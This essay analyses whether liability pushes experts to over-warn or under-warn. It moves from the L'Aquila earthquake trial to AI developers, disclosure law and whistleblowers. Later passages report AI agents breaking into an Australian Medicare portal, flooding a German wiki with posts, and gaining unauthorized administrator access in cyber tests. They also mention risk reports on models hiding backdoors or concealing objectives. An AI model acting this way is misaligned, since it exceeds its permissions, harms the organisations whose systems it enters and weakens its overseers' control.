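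| Question | Trial court, 2012 | Appeal court, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the scientists have to assess? | The whole risk, including weak buildings and where people lived | The meaning of the small shocks, using the science of the time |
| Did the law tell them how? | Yes, through duties of forecasting and prevention | No, it was too vague |
| Who was responsible for what the public heard? | Everyone at the meeting | Only the Civil Protection Department |

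Billi also blamed the scientists for not challenging the theory about energy, which he thought Barberi had raised at the meeting. The appeal judges decided that nobody had discussed it at the meeting. They also found no proof that the scientists knew officials would use their advice to make a public statement.

The appeal judges went further and held that the scientists had been right, because in 2009 there was no reason to think that the small shocks had made a large earthquake more likely. Some seismologists disagreed. *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015) reports an interview with Francesco Mulargia, who said that 99 in 100 swarms of small earthquakes don't lead to a major one, but a swarm is still "an important warning sign."

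If the chance of a major earthquake was about 1%, the scientists had good reason not to recommend evacuating a city for weeks. But spending a few hours outdoors after a strong shock is far less disruptive than an evacuation, so it makes sense even when the chance of a major earthquake is too low to justify evacuating. The local custom of going outside was a sensible precaution, and De Bernardinis gave people a reason to abandon it. If he had said nothing, more of them would probably have gone outside.

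The courts also had to decide whether the defendants' words could have caused deaths. The defence argued that the victims had freely chosen to stay indoors, and that this choice broke the link between the defendants' conduct and the deaths. Antonello Ciccozzi, an anthropologist who advised the prosecution, argued that official reassurance had changed how people thought about the shocks. In *Il terremoto dell'Aquila e il processo alla Commissione Grandi Rischi* (2014), he attributes some of the deaths to a combination of the earthquake, the collapse of houses and people's belief in the "energy drain."

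Billi treated the sociological theory behind this argument as a scientific law. Crispi explains that the appeal judges refused to, because nobody had properly tested the theory. They relied instead on common experience, which suggests that people usually take official statements seriously when science seems to support them. For each victim, they then looked for evidence that the person used to go outside after shocks, had heard De Bernardinis's message and had stayed in because of it. The Court of Cassation approved this method.

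Much of the evidence came from relatives and friends, who had to remember, after losing someone, why that person had stayed in bed. Hindsight could easily have made the interview seem more influential than it was. Some victims may have stayed in because they were tired after months of shocks. Crispi also reports that legal scholars worry this approach turns manslaughter into a crime of giving bad information, regardless of the harm it did.

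### Did Italy begin to over-warn?

On January 31, 2013, three months after Billi's verdict, the Civil Protection Department warned of possible strong shocks in the Garfagnana, a Tuscan valley where there had been tremors for a week. According to a timeline by the local news site barganews (2013), the mayor of Castelnuovo received the warning at 9 p.m., advised residents on Twitter at 10:19 to "sleep away from home," and then decided to evacuate the historic centre. The mayor of Barga issued similar advice 20 minutes later. Thousands of people were advised to spend the night in cars or school buildings, and staff evacuated hospitals and care homes, but no earthquake came.

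In the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* (2013), Franco Gabrielli, Bertolaso's successor, called such alarmism "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence." His spokeswoman, Francesca Maffini, said that if the risk was anywhere between zero and 40%, scientists would now say 40%, even if they thought it was closer to zero. If she was right, scientists were overstating the probability as well as warning more readily, and the mayors could not correct for it.

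Gabrielli and Maffini worked for the department whose former deputy head had just received a prison sentence, so they had reason to criticise the trial. Stefano Gresta, the president of Italy's national institute of geophysics, agreed that the convictions had had a big impact, but he thought the warning had also become garbled as it passed between officials. The valley had also had a false alarm in January 1985, long before any seismologist was prosecuted. According to Blitz Quotidiano (2013), the television news broadcast an alert for strong shocks and people left their homes, but no strong shocks came. Critics then accused the civil protection authorities of causing a false alarm, which is a crime in Italy with a maximum sentence of six months. Billi sentenced the scientists to six years.

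It isn't clear that the 2013 alarm was over-warning. Suppose the chance of a destructive earthquake that night was 1 in 1,000, and that it would have killed one in 200 of the people who stayed indoors. Sleeping elsewhere would then have saved an average of one life per 200,000 people. If a life is worth $5 million, the benefit was $25 per person, which may not justify a night in a car. If the chance of an earthquake was 1 in 100, the benefit was $250 per person and the alarm was sensible.

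*The L'Aquila sentences*, published in the European Physical Society's *EPS News* in 2015, claimed that the threat of liability had led some scientists to raise false or exaggerated alarms, but it didn't name any.

Italian mayors also have reason to fear prosecution. In November 2011 a flood in Genoa killed six people, some of whom had gone to collect children from school. In 2016 a court sentenced the mayor at the time, Marta Vincenzi, to five years in prison, later reduced. Prosecutors had argued that she should have closed the schools, though they also accused her of helping to falsify the record of the flood. Mayors now often close schools when forecasters issue a severe weather alert, and people commonly attribute this to cases like hers. They may be right, but closing schools when the streets might flood is not obviously excessive. Comparing closures before and after the conviction,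 on days with similar forecasts, would better test whether it made mayors more cautious.

### Have experts stopped advising?

The day after Billi's verdict, the physicist Luciano Maiani resigned as president of the Major Risks Commission, saying it could not work calmly under such conditions. Scientists abroad expected others to follow. In *L'Aquila verdict*, Aspinall predicted that the case would affect whether scientists helped with hazards in foreign countries, and perhaps whether they advised their own governments.

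Evidence of a lasting withdrawal is harder to find. The commission still had scientists willing to serve on it. In February 2015, nine months before the final ruling, one member, Mulargia, publicly criticised the appeal judges for underestimating the danger from swarms.

Experts can also protect themselves by staying in their posts and saying less. *Implications of legal scrutiny processes* (Bretton, Gottsmann and colleagues, 2015) cites research on Montserrat, a British island in the Caribbean with an active volcano, where scientists were worrying about liability by 2002, well before L'Aquila. They began to give advice through a formal committee, largely to protect themselves, and its reports carried a disclaimer that the government was responsible for its own decisions.

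Gresta drew a similar lesson from the L'Aquila convictions, telling the BBC that scientists' role must be "exclusively limited to our results and interpretations." The final ruling gives scientists a reason to agree, because the courts cleared the six partly on the ground that informing the public was someone else's job. But part of the problem in 2009 was that the scientists were not on the air, and the official who spoke for them got the science wrong. Lucy Jones, a science adviser at the US Geological Survey, told Physics World that the acquittals seemed appropriate but did not vindicate seismologists' usual procedures. "We need to take responsibility for how the information is communicated," she said.

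### Cases in other countries

Chile had a case much like L'Aquila. After a huge earthquake in February 2010, officials issued a tsunami alert and then withdrew it, partly because the navy's ocean service had given them unclear information. Bretton and colleagues describe how Mario Ovando heard the regional governor say on the radio that there was no risk of a tsunami, and decided to stay home. A tsunami killed him 20 minutes later. In 2013 the Supreme Court ordered the state to pay his family more than $55,000. Prosecutors separately charged seven officials, some of them with manslaughter.

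The volcano on New Zealand's Raoul Island killed a government ranger in 2006 while he was sampling its crater lake. The labour regulator investigated his employer and GNS Science, the research institute that monitored the volcano. The regulator criticised neither, but recommended safer ways of working.

The country's regulators were tougher after Whakaari, a volcano also called White Island, erupted in December 2019 and killed 22 people, most of them tourists. GNS Science had raised the volcano's alert level three weeks earlier, but tours had continued. In 2020 the safety regulator charged 13 organisations and individuals, including GNS Science. The institute pleaded guilty in 2023 to an offence concerning the safety of helicopter pilots it had hired to take its staff to the island, and a judge fined it NZ$54,000 in March 2024. The conviction was about the safety of contractors, so it gives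 volcanologists little reason to change their public warnings, although facing charges for more than two years may have worried them.

The investigation in Spain concerns a warning that came too late. On October 29, 2024, floods killed more than 220 people in Valencia province. The national weather agency had issued its highest warning that morning, but the regional government did not send an alert to people's phones until 8:11 p.m., when many victims were already dead or trapped. In March 2025 an investigating judge named as suspects Salomé Pradas, the former regional official responsible for emergencies, and her former deputy, Emilio Argüeso. The region's president, Carlos Mazón, announced his resignation that November. At the end of 2025 the judge was still investigating and nobody had stood trial.

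None of these cases has so far produced a lasting conviction of a scientific adviser for an honest forecast that proved wrong. Officials who reassured the public or failed to pass on a warning have fared worse.

### Silence or greater care?

Whether liability leads to over-warning depends on what courts punish. Suppose a seismologist thinks there is a 1% chance of a major earthquake in the next few weeks. She can say there is no danger, say the chance is 1%, or call for an evacuation. She can safely give the 1% figure if courts punish only unfounded reassurance, but if they punish any advice that leaves people at home, as Billi came close to doing, she is safe only if she calls for an evacuation.

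The seismologist can't know which kind of judge she would face, and even a scientist who wins may spend years in court. Enzo Boschi, one of the six, told Cartlidge he had been "crossing the desert" for four years. Maffini thought the trial itself had frightened scientists more than the verdict. Suppose the seismologist worried only about a trial and the embarrassment of a false alarm, and a trial would be 500 times as bad for her. If every miss led to a trial, she would warn once the probability of an earthquake reached about 0.2%. If only one miss in 50 did, her threshold would be about 9%. Such trials are rare, so they should have little effect on a scientist who judges the odds correctly. But after a case as famous as L'Aquila, many scientists may overestimate their chance of being tried.

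Liability can also make officials more careful. Bretton and colleagues hope that the prospect of scrutiny will encourage scientists and officials to manage risks better, and not just to protect themselves. They admit that this is difficult without recognised standards for communicating hazards. The case for deterrence is stronger for officials like Bertolaso, who had decided what the experts would say before they met, because holding such officials liable for false reassurance need not frighten honest advisers. But the deterrent was weak in his case, because a court acquitted him in 2016.

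Prosecution also depends heavily on luck. In August 1976 Tazieff said people could return to work by day near a volcano that, according to the later reanalysis, had about a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption. De Bernardinis dismissed a danger of about 1%, going by Mulargia's figure. Tazieff had much better scientific reasons for his opinion, but he was reassuring people about what may have been a much larger risk. No court examined his advice, because the magmatic eruption never happened. Courts that act only after a disaster share the public's outcome bias, and an official who wrongly says there is no danger when the risk is 1% will avoid their scrutiny 99 times in 100.

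## Do AI developers gain more from alarm or from reassurance?

Unlike seismologists, AI developers sell the technology whose dangers they describe. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." Later that month, as Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports, the heads of major AI companies pleaded with the United Nations to regulate the technology. In October, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

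Some critics think warnings about the dangers of AI are good for developers' business. If so, developers have a reason to over-warn that has nothing to do with blame. But developers who admit to a danger can lose customers, money and legal protection, which gives them a reason to under-warn.

### Is alarm a form of advertising?

Critics have previously accused AI developers of gaining from alarm. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who argued that OpenAI needn't worry about scaring off customers when it is selling "fearsome power." Marx (2026) similarly argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of AI escaping its makers' control may impress investors.

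Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the companies' leaders held these views before they had companies, that experts elsewhere share them, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb." Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was already discussing the risk that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity in October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry, which is strong evidence that he didn't invent his fears to sell shares. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders are sincere but says their belief is no reason for anyone else to share it.

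Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that an honest warning can still help sell AI, whether or not the speaker intends it to. A system described as able to end civilization also sounds able to handle routine office work. Selection could fill the industry with sincere people whose fears also attract money. People who expected little of AI in 2013 didn't found companies to build it, and investors had more reason to back founders who expected a great deal.

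Alexander's second argument helps here because it concerns academics, who have no shares to sell. In a 2024 survey he cites, over half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. He also mentions Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. LeCun's company shows that a founder can raise a lot of money without predicting disaster.

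Serazio's own research raises a doubt about his theory too. He studied more than 70 commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment, with AI shown organizing book clubs and writing fan letters. If danger sold AI to the public, the commercials should contain some hint of it. Danger may work better on investors, but in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of Anthropic's share prospectus that the company played the danger down and tried to sound like a normal company. So developers don't seem to rely on fear when they ask most directly for money. A better test would show investors or customers the same claims about a product, with and without a warning, and compare what they would pay.

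Even if Serazio is right, the danger may not be small, because a warning from someone who warns too readily is weak evidence of danger rather than evidence of safety.

Other critics object to what the warnings leave out. Marx considers environmental damage the greater threat. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, so people discuss the probability of extinction instead of asking why they should trust those who warn of it. But the earlier warnings Ball lists include those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company.

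The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is easier to test. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Editors and legislators might still be distracted, because they have limited space and time.

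### Do warnings bring rules that favour incumbents?

In November 2026 Amodei proposed laws for the most advanced developers, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control.

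Rules can give large AI companies an advantage over smaller ones if complying costs every company about the same amount. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, if compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a rival with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 10%. Anthropic could gain an advantage from such rules even if its CEO, Dario Amodei, supported them only for safety reasons.

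Lawmakers can avoid this problem by exempting smaller companies. California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This delay could hurt the leading company most by giving rivals time to catch up, though it might also discourage them from racing ahead.

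The history of Amodei's idea also suggests that it wasn't a plan to protect incumbents. In 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, he hired an adviser who suggested that AI companies form a coalition to avoid an arms race. Alexander, citing a New Yorker article, says that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. At least one executive who wanted to beat competitors apparently saw no commercial advantage in the proposal.

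Much of the industry is still fighting regulation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Silicon Valley-backed political campaign groups that want to minimize restrictions on AI. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders are promoting the claim that safety warnings are a "psyop," perhaps on behalf of big technology companies. These insiders presumably don't expect alarm to help them. Anthropic may have different interests, so this is better evidence against an industry-wide plot to raise alarm than against the possibility that one company is raising alarm to gain an advantage.

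Fear can also concentrate power without anyone intending it. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI more consolidated and less transparent. For example, if a developer gives only a few trusted companies access to a dangerous model, those companies gain an advantage and outsiders can't examine the model. Whether restricting access is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the model is, regardless of why the developer is afraid.

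### What alarm costs a developer

A developer loses little by warning about AI in general, because the warning also applies to its competitors, but a warning about its own product gives customers a reason to buy another. Anthropic promoted its "strongest safeguards" as the alarm of September 2026 threatened to disrupt its share sale, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Its choice to reassure people suggests that fear was not its best advertisement.

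Safety measures can also put customers off. *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, a commentator's essay, argues that users rejected "overly preachy models" and that companies in a race came to see safety as a cost. Anthropic's filing partly supports the second point. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company admits its models' abilities may outpace its safety measures, while its success depends on having the best models. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

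Raising an alarm can also hurt a developer by prompting governments to restrict its models. In June 2026 the United States limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 to some American companies over cybersecurity concerns, and President Trump asked OpenAI to delay its own releases (*OECD's US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns (2026)*). A developer that expects this response has a reason to describe its next model more calmly. But officials may learn of the danger anyway, and then the developer would gain little by keeping quiet.

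Lawyers might also advise silence because a company that has publicly described a danger will struggle to persuade a court that it could not have foreseen the harm. But courts can hold a company liable for failing to warn its customers. Vague warnings about the technology as a whole may look like a safe compromise, since they show concern without identifying a fault in any product.

### The Medicare breach

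An AI agent is a program that carries out a task with little or no supervision. Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public data, though the government said no personal information was involved. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from e-mails and text messages that the government released.

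| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI e-mails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| September 24 | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

Fear of blame can't explain the whole delay. OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of agent runs, so it may not have known about it for most of the first 54 days. The Australian government was responsible for the time after the e-mail. That leaves at least 29 days in which OpenAI knew about the breach but didn't tell the agency.

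OpenAI then wrote to a public address for reporting security flaws, and nobody noticed the message until the next day. In it, OpenAI admitted that its model had read files and created one on the server, but the subject line was "security vulnerability," which might equally describe a helpful tip or a break-in. Albanese complained about both the lateness and the manner of the notification, and said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. He had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in New York, where Altman had just joined other AI leaders in warning the United Nations.

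OpenAI had recently left another incident undisclosed. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the posts and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

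OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already. That is a poor reason, because people need to know how often a problem occurs as well as what it looks like. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a less flattering explanation from Reuters, that the company had known for weeks but kept quiet while facing criticism over its agents' breach of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

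OpenAI e-mailed the Australian agency within days of promising to set disclosure rules. Embarrassment over the wiki may have hastened the message, or the company may have planned to send it anyway. OpenAI then became much more open. By October 16 it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

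A company that publishes 19 incidents looks worse than one that publishes none, even if the second has had more. If customers and politicians respond only to the count, they will punish openness. OpenAI's critics had a stronger case when they blamed it for the delay, because a company can avoid that blame by reporting sooner.

### Ratings given as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models had, including tighter security against theft of the model and filters to block dangerous requests about weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it hadn't concluded that the model could do so. In July OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability, although it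 had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

These are precautionary ratings, which reverse the burden of proof that Morton Thiokol's engineers faced when they opposed the launch of *Challenger*. The developer has to apply the stronger safeguards unless it can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. This makes sense if a missed danger would be far worse than some needless filtering. It also burdens the developer more than a speech about extinction does, because filters take effort to build and can block harmless questions from paying customers.

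But "we can't rule it out" is as vague as "could." A developer might give the same rating to a model with a 2% chance of having the capability and one with a 40% chance. The rating can also serve as advertising, since it implies that a model is powerful. Serazio's argument is stronger here than for extinction, because buyers may reasonably infer that a model good at dangerous biology is good at other biology too.

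In February 2026 OpenAI extended the practice to cybersecurity, rating GPT-5.3-Codex "High" as a precaution. By December it had rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical," its highest level. The UK AI Security Institute said its own tests supported that rating, after both models broke into its hardest simulated company network. The network had no active defenders, but the result makes it hard to dismiss the earlier caution about cyberattacks as hype. Biological ratings are harder to check because testers can't have novices try to build a weapon.

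Competition can weaken these commitments. OpenAI's 2025 safety policy allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to halt training unilaterally if its safety measures proved inadequate, partly because its rivals would continue. It now also publishes risk reports with more detail than a rating can give. The report covering Claude Opus 4.6 examines several ways a model could cause a catastrophe, such as hiding backdoors in code or corrupting the data used to train its successors.

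### What the law makes expensive

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must first describe the risks to investors. If it leaves out an important one and the price falls, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. An unnecessary warning only adds a few words, and may help the company in court if a hopeful forecast proves wrong. Regulators discourage generic warnings, but shareholders can't recover losses on the grounds that a document was too gloomy. The company therefore faces far more blame for omitting a risk than for warning unnecessarily.

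The risk section of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills. But the risk section of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, has 50,400. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks, so length is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is.

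The content of the warnings is more unusual. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports warnings that models might conceal their objectives, that Anthropic may become less able to measure their alignment, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Saying that AI "could" pose an existential risk is consistent with both that estimate and one of 0.1%.

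Companies can be sued for warning that a problem might happen when it already has. A federal appeals court let investors pursue such claims over data problems against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023. This gives AI developers a reason to report incidents that have already happened alongside future dangers. Anthropic disclosed in its filing that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One had used a password it found to gain administrator control and had accessed somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight.

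Securities law still protects investors, not the public. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus addressed to the public. The Medicare breach, for example, alarmed a government but may have been too small to matter to anyone valuing OpenAI's shares, so a prospectus written for investors could leave it out.

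Two newer laws require developers to tell governments about incidents.

| | California's SB 53 | The European Union's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of the most advanced models | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" |
| What they must report | Injury or death after a model is stolen or escapes control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Serious harm to people, property or the environment, serious disruption of vital infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights |
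| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

OpenAI's 29-day delay would have broken California's deadline, but the Medicare breach probably didn't count as an incident under SB 53, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The breach probably wouldn't have met Europe's definition either, had it happened there. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover accidents involving internal agents. Both laws are therefore better at revealing disasters than the small failures that might precede them.

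SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The ban's wording covers exaggeration and false reassurance equally. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a prosecutor would find it very hard to prove that a forecast of extinction was unreasonable or made in bad faith.

### Over-warning and under-reporting at once

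A developer can exaggerate future dangers while hiding present failures, because the two kinds of statement carry different risks. A forecast about superintelligence identifies no victim and may take years to test, whereas a report of a break-in identifies someone who may soon sue. The computer scientist Cal Newport, quoted in Moneywise's *What’s ‘doom trolling’*, accuses AI companies of solemnly describing the harms their models will cause while "acting helpless" to prevent them. That position would suit a company that didn't want to discuss its models' recent behavior.

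Suppose that reporting an incident brings a company 10 units of blame, and being caught hiding it brings 25. The company can expect less blame from staying silent if the chance of exposure is below 40%. Its speeches about the future hardly affect this calculation. Fines for late reports would lower that threshold, and outsiders who search for incidents, as the Nightingale Collective did, raise the chance of exposure.

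It is easier to show that a company under-reports than that it over-warns. A developer that believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe isn't over-warning when it says so, even if the statement helps to sell its products. For a harm as great as human extinction, a much smaller chance could justify a warning. Critics would need evidence that the company's leaders privately think the probability is lower than they say. Board papers, internal forecasts and the figures a company gives its insurers could provide this. If executives told the United Nations that an event had a 20% chance and told an insurer 1%, they would be misleading one of them.

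Investigators of an incident need to know when the agent acted, when staff noticed, when managers decided what to do, and when the company told the people affected. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents (2025)* recommends that developers keep information such as activity logs and details of an agent's tools and access, and give it to investigators on request. With those records, investigators could distinguish a company that failed to notice a breach from one that knew about it and delayed disclosing it.

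Outsiders can also estimate how much a company leaves out. If researchers search the records of affected websites and find ten incidents, six of which the company has already reported, that suggests it reports about 60% of its incidents. The researchers have to find the incidents independently of the company's reports, so they can't rely on lists compiled from published accounts. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses news reports for its incident monitor, which had an entry on OpenAI's agents by July 2026 (*OECD's OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches (2026)*). *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the research group METR, lists 44 cases of agents clearly acting against users' intentions, but it too can include only incidents that somebody documented. Even an independent search would tend to find incidents that were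 hard to hide, which companies are also more likely to report, so the true share could be well below 60%.

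## What AI researchers and safety advocates gain and lose by raising an alarm

Employees of AI companies often learn about dangers before outsiders do, but they can lose money and friends by speaking up. Academics have no company shares to lose, but they need the respect of colleagues who dislike speculation. Staff of safety organisations, by contrast, have donors who already fear a catastrophe. If people only followed these incentives, employees and academics would say less than they believe, and safety advocates would say more.

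### The price of speaking

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that year, refused to sign, which Alexander writes could have cost him $2 million. OpenAI then said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released most former employees from the promise.

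A penalty like this suppresses more warnings than blame for false alarms does, because it applies even when the warning is correct. Imagine an employee who would find keeping silent before a disaster as bad as losing $1 million. If only a false alarm cost her $2 million, she would speak up if she thought disaster was more than about 67% likely. If any warning cost her $2 million, she would stay silent even if she was certain of disaster.

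In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter known as "Right to Warn." They asked for protection from retaliation and complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Anonymous signers can't gain fame from a letter, so this is fairly good evidence that some employees were afraid, but it doesn't show how many were.

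Employees now have more formal protection. OpenAI (2026) has published a policy that it says protects employees' right to raise concerns about safety, and California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. But a policy can't prevent every kind of retaliation, and some insiders who have spoken privately to campaigners expect subtle consequences rather than dismissal.

AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, has published 22 cases, 16 of them anonymous. In all six named cases, AIWI found that the person tried internal channels first and that the company eventually changed something. One of the six is Timnit Gebru, whom Google pushed out after its executives blocked her from publishing research on AI ethics. These cases suggest that speaking up can work, but they leave out people who complained internally and gave up, or who never complained. AIWI has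 designed a survey that asks insiders what stops them from speaking, though the most frightened employees may not trust it enough to answer.

Some evidence suggests that employees worry more in private than in public. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a US government-commissioned report whose co-author said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate." Qureshi summarises more recent off-the-record interviews with researchers at leading companies who acknowledged the risks but kept building AI. Fear of punishment could explain this pattern, but so could ordinary discretion or the wish to keep an interesting and well-paid job.

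### Jacob Coxon's resignation

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, he wrote on X that people in the industry sincerely think AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade." The post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune's reporter complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do.

Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before they can keep any of their shares. Coxon left after four, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, and said he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. However, Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before. They might lose value if his warning led to restrictions on AI, or gain value if talk of danger impresses investors. He also reached a larger audience than most researchers will,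 which could be valuable to someone who wanted to become an advocate, although he said he was leaving the industry.

Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. He was also not exposing a hidden failure. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he never called the companies' safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate for the pressure they were under.

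Coxon also accused others of under-warning. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. This is one man's account of private conversations, and listeners can't check it. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about what people there believe. Hubinger still worked at the company, so at least some senior staff felt free to make alarming statements about AI in general. A junior employee might not be able to describe a particular failure at Anthropic as safely.

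In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) objects that Coxon offered no evidence for his claim and few details of how extinction might happen. Hubinger estimated a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within about ten years. Jones says this forecast relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, and that there is no evidence of that either.

Jones is right that a resignation isn't an argument, and that journalists should ask where a figure like 10% comes from. But saying there is no evidence of self-improvement goes too far. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and research under human supervision is still a long way from the runaway process that Hubinger fears. But it is some evidence, and readers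 can ask how Anthropic produced it.

Jones also has an audience to please. His essay first appeared on the website of Pull the Plug, a movement that campaigns against the harms of AI, and he argues that talk of extinction hides everyday harms such as copyright theft and bias. That doesn't make his complaint about missing evidence less valid.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of leading AI companies published a much milder warning, "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The letter had 1,224 signatures by the next day. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a count from the first evening.

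| Employer | Signers | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Most of these people risked little by signing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Being wrong alone does the most harm to a reputation, and an employee who signs alongside a thousand colleagues also avoids that risk. By contrast, no current OpenAI employee signed "Right to Warn" by name in 2024.

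The signers also had something to gain. If the government helped all the companies slow down together, employees who feared the race could keep their jobs and shares, whereas Coxon could act on his fears only by leaving.

The table is an unreliable measure of how worried each company's staff are. Anthropic may attract more worried people, but the letter's organisers may also have had more friends there. The employee numbers came from LinkedIn and presumably include salespeople and accountants. Many of the 96% who hadn't signed by the first evening had probably only just heard of the letter, so they may not have disagreed or been afraid.

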